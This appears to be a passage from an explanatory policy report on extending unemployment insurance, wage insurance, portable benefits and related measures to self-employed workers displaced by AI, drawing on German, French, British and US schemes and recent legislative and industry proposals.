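Few people have used the schemes in Germany and France. Germany lets people who leave a job to start a business stay in its unemployment insurance if they apply within three months. The monthly contribution roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2012, and by the late 2010s fewer than 100,000 of about four million self-employed Germans had this cover. France introduced a benefit for owners of failed businesses in 2019 and expected almost 30,000 recipients a year. Only about 1,000 people received it in the first two years, mainly because owners usually qualified only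 if a court was winding up their business. France relaxed that condition in 2022.

Germany's social insurance fund for artists and writers has about 190,000 members. Members pay roughly half of their health and pension contributions, as employees do. The government and the companies that buy their work pay the rest, the companies through a levy of about 5 percent on fees. Membership is compulsory for those who qualify, so people at lower risk can't opt out. The fund covers illustrators and journalists but not bookkeepers, and it doesn't insure anyone against losing clients.

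The largest test was Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which paid federal benefits to self-employed Americans and others outside the regular system from March 2020 to September 2021. It cost about $130 billion and reached millions of self-employed people within months. But applicants could at first certify their own eligibility and get the minimum payment without proving what they had earned. The Department of Labor later estimated that about 36 percent of PUA spending was improper, which includes payments with missing paperwork as well as fraud. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework on AI and work, notes that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that broke down under the volume of pandemic claims.

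Britain based its pandemic grants on tax returns instead, averaging profits over up to three years. That made false claims harder, but it initially excluded the newly self-employed, a group that would include displaced workers.

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) provides little evidence about how a permanent scheme would work. Its recipients had paid no contributions, and public health orders explained why many of them had no work. A designer whose clients switch to AI has no such order to prove why the work stopped.

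### Options for workers displaced by AI

**A right to return to benefits** would suit people who are unsure whether their business will work. An American's claim normally expires a year after she files it. If she uses 10 of her 26 weeks of benefits, freelances for 15 months and then has to give up the business, she loses the other 16, and her freelance income doesn't count towards a new claim. Germans can return to unused benefits for up to four years. France also preserves these rights, although it now limits how much founders can draw while the business is running. Because the benefit is based on old wage records, founders can't raise it by hiding business income. Officials still have to check that they have stopped trading and are looking for work. A right to return doesn't help people who have already used up their benefits.

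**Portable benefits** are accounts for health cover, sick leave or retirement that stay with a worker when she changes clients. They would help freelancers who have regular corporate clients, if those clients pay in. Palagashvili's *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that ten US states had passed laws on voluntary accounts by July 2026. Under these laws, a company's contribution does not by itself turn a contractor into an employee. A bill by Senator Bill Cassidy would make it easier for companies to offer such benefits nationwide, according to Axios' *Republican senators unveil "portable benefits" bill for gig workers* (2025).

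Governments could also create savings accounts for self-employed people to use when their income falls. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming Unemployment Insurance for the Twenty First Century Workforce* proposed letting them put in up to $200 a year, with matching contributions. People drawing on their own savings have little reason to fake a claim. But even with a dollar-for-dollar match, ten years of maximum contributions would come to $4,000 before interest, less than the household in the earlier example spends in a month.

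**Income averaging** calculates tax or benefits from several years' income instead of one. Suppose the tax rate is 12 percent up to $50,000 and 22 percent above that. A consultant who makes $20,000 one year and $100,000 the next pays $19,400 over the two years, while someone who makes $60,000 in both years pays $16,400. Averaging would save the consultant $3,000, but it doesn't help someone who earns little every year.

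**Wage insurance** pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less than the old one. The best American evidence comes from a study by the economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, summarised in Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024). They examined a programme for people who lost jobs because of international trade. Everyone in it could choose training and longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could also choose wage insurance, which paid up to half of the difference in pay for up to two years. People just above and just below 50 were otherwise much alike, so comparing them shows what wage insurance added.

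The data covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms between 2007 and 2014. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 (26 percent) more, not counting the insurance payments, mostly because they found work sooner. The programme paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

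These results may not apply to office workers displaced by AI. The people in the study had less education than the average displaced worker. The programme also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than about $50,000 to $55,000, so the analyst who lost a $90,000 job and was offered $72,000 would have received nothing. Faster job search helps only if employers are hiring. Hyman, Kovak and Leive caution that a larger programme might lead employers to offer lower wages, and Anthropic describes the evidence from Canada and Germany as less encouraging.

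The study can't show how wage insurance would work for the self-employed either, because its employment records mostly leave them out. Some of the measured rise in employment could come from people who would otherwise have worked for themselves. Extending the payments to business owners would also reward them for hiding income. If the analyst made $60,000 from consulting, insurance covering half the drop from her old $90,000 salary would pay her $15,000. If she left out a quarter of her income, as self-employed Americans do on average in household surveys, the payment would rise to $22,500.

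Recent proposals would mainly help people who find another job. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, would pay people over a certain age who take a lower-paid job because of AI. A bill in the New York State Senate defines new employment as "a job accepted" after receiving unemployment benefits, which seems to exclude people who start a business.

### Which proposals mention self-employment?

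The bill that has gone furthest is H.R. 6431, the NO BOSS Act, which would open Self-Employment Assistance to more people on unemployment benefits. The House passed it by voice vote on 27 April 2026 (Congressional Record (2026)), and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the next day (US Congress' *H.R. 6431* (2026)). Three senators introduced their own version in July. Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Lankford introduce bill to help unemployed workers start small businesses* (2026) presents the Senate version as a response to AI, which the sponsors expect to destroy jobs but also make businesses easier to start.

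The bill would probably change less than its supporters hope. It doubles the limit on participation to 10 percent of a state's claimants, but participation is far below the current limit. Dropping the rule that participants must be likely to use up their benefits should matter more, but the House text adds no money for training and doesn't require states to run the scheme. It also gives participants no right to return to benefits if their business fails.

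Senate Democrats introduced a much broader bill in October 2026. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that it would set national minimum standards and allow up to 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. The Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) has sections on self-employment assistance, on who counts as an employee and on a "jobseeker allowance". In a similar bill from 2025, that allowance was for unemployed people outside the regular system, including the self-employed and those who had never had a job, according to a summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office (2025). All these federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

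AI companies have also made non-binding proposals. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes helping workers start AI-powered businesses with shared tools and financing. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* calls this a product pitch because the proposal gives government no stated role. OpenAI would also gain if more people started businesses that depend on AI. Anthropic's framework focuses on wage insurance, training and income support.

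The most novel idea is "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when an occupation as a whole changes. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, is designing a prototype with a grant from OpenAI, and results are due in 2027, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). This insurance could make claims much easier to check, because one copywriter can't fake a fall in demand for all copywriters. But it might pay copywriters who are still busy, and pay nothing to a designer who loses all her clients while demand for designers is healthy.

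European governments are paying more attention to who counts as self-employed. Britain opened a consultation in October 2026 on employment status and protections for the self-employed (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Make Work Pay*, 2026). The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work. The directive would not cover an insurer that dismisses its analysts and hires them back as contractors. In *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) urge the European Commission to test whether unemployment insurance could withstand large job losses from AI.

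### Should governments encourage self-employment?

Supporters say that displaced workers have skills that would otherwise go unused, and that current rules make them apply for jobs they don't want. *Federal and State Leaders Take Aim at Empowering America’s Flexible Workforce*, by Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, argues for removing barriers that make it harder for self-employed people to get benefits. Supporters' best evidence is the French reform, which led more unemployed people to start businesses without any visible fall in the quality of their firms.

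Critics reply that self-employment moves risk from companies to workers and gives employers a reason to reclassify employees as contractors. The analyst cost her employer about $109,500 a year, counting payroll tax, health insurance and pension. If the employer makes her a contractor at $90,000 for the same work, it saves about $19,500. After paying self-employment tax and replacing her insurance and pension, she is about $18,400 worse off before income tax. If the employer had to contribute $2,000 to a portable account for her, it would still keep most of its saving, so such accounts don't remove the reason to reclassify employees.

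There is evidence that delivery companies relabel employees as self-employed. CWU Eastern No5 Branch, part of a British postal union, says in *GOVERNMENT ANNOUNCEMENT ON ENDING BOGUS SELF-EMPLOYMENT* (2026) that parcel companies do this to avoid sick pay, holiday pay and employers' social insurance. In *Reynolds vows to close bogus self-employment loophole*, Jones (2026) reports a minister's claim that up to 100,000 workers would receive the living wage if the practice ended. Nobody has measured how often employers relabel office staff whose work AI has changed.

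Palagashvili's American figures fit both sides' accounts. The number of solo self-employed people in the ten occupations most exposed to AI rose by 20 percent between 2022–23 and 2025, but hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Among management analysts, the solo self-employed share rose from 5.6 percent to 7.0 percent by early 2026. AI may have made it easier to work alone, as Palagashvili suggests, but employers may also have stopped hiring or moved staff onto contracts. She cautions that the patterns are descriptive and that household surveys can't show why people became self-employed. Tax records could help if they showed how many new contractors get most of their income from their former employer.

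Surveys of what workers want have also produced conflicting results. *Workers need real security and flexibility, not pro-employer portable benefits proposals*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, cites polling in which contract, freelance and temporary workers overwhelmingly preferred permanent jobs. But in a 2023 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about 80 percent of independent contractors preferred their arrangement. The first poll included temporary workers, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither survey singled out people who had recently lost a job.

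A government could combine the two sides' policies by letting people keep their benefit rights when they start a business and penalising employers that relabel staff as self-employed. It has less reason to urge self-employment on people who would not otherwise choose it, because there is little evidence that doing so raises their incomes.

### An engineer, a clerk and a graduate

Encouraging self-employment makes most sense for a senior engineer with savings and former clients. She mainly needs affordable health cover and the option of returning to her benefits, and income averaging would help if her earnings are uneven. She may not need a grant. If her only client is her old employer, someone should check whether she is in practice still an employee.

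A payroll clerk faces a greater risk if she is pushed into self-employment, because she probably has less saved and AI can do much of what she would sell. Longer unemployment benefits and help finding another job would usually serve her better. If she finds a job that pays less, wage insurance could make up part of the difference. If nobody hires her and she starts a business, she needs a minimum income while she looks for customers.

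Most of these measures would do almost nothing for a graduate who has never had a job. He has no old wage to insure and no unemployment benefits to return to, and the NO BOSS Act covers only people who qualify for them. He could get a jobseeker allowance, or the payments that Anthropic suggests for people who can't find a first job, though it would start those only when unemployment reached about 10 percent. Either could support him while he tries freelancing, but he would still lack the experience that clients pay for, so he probably needs a first job more than help starting a business.
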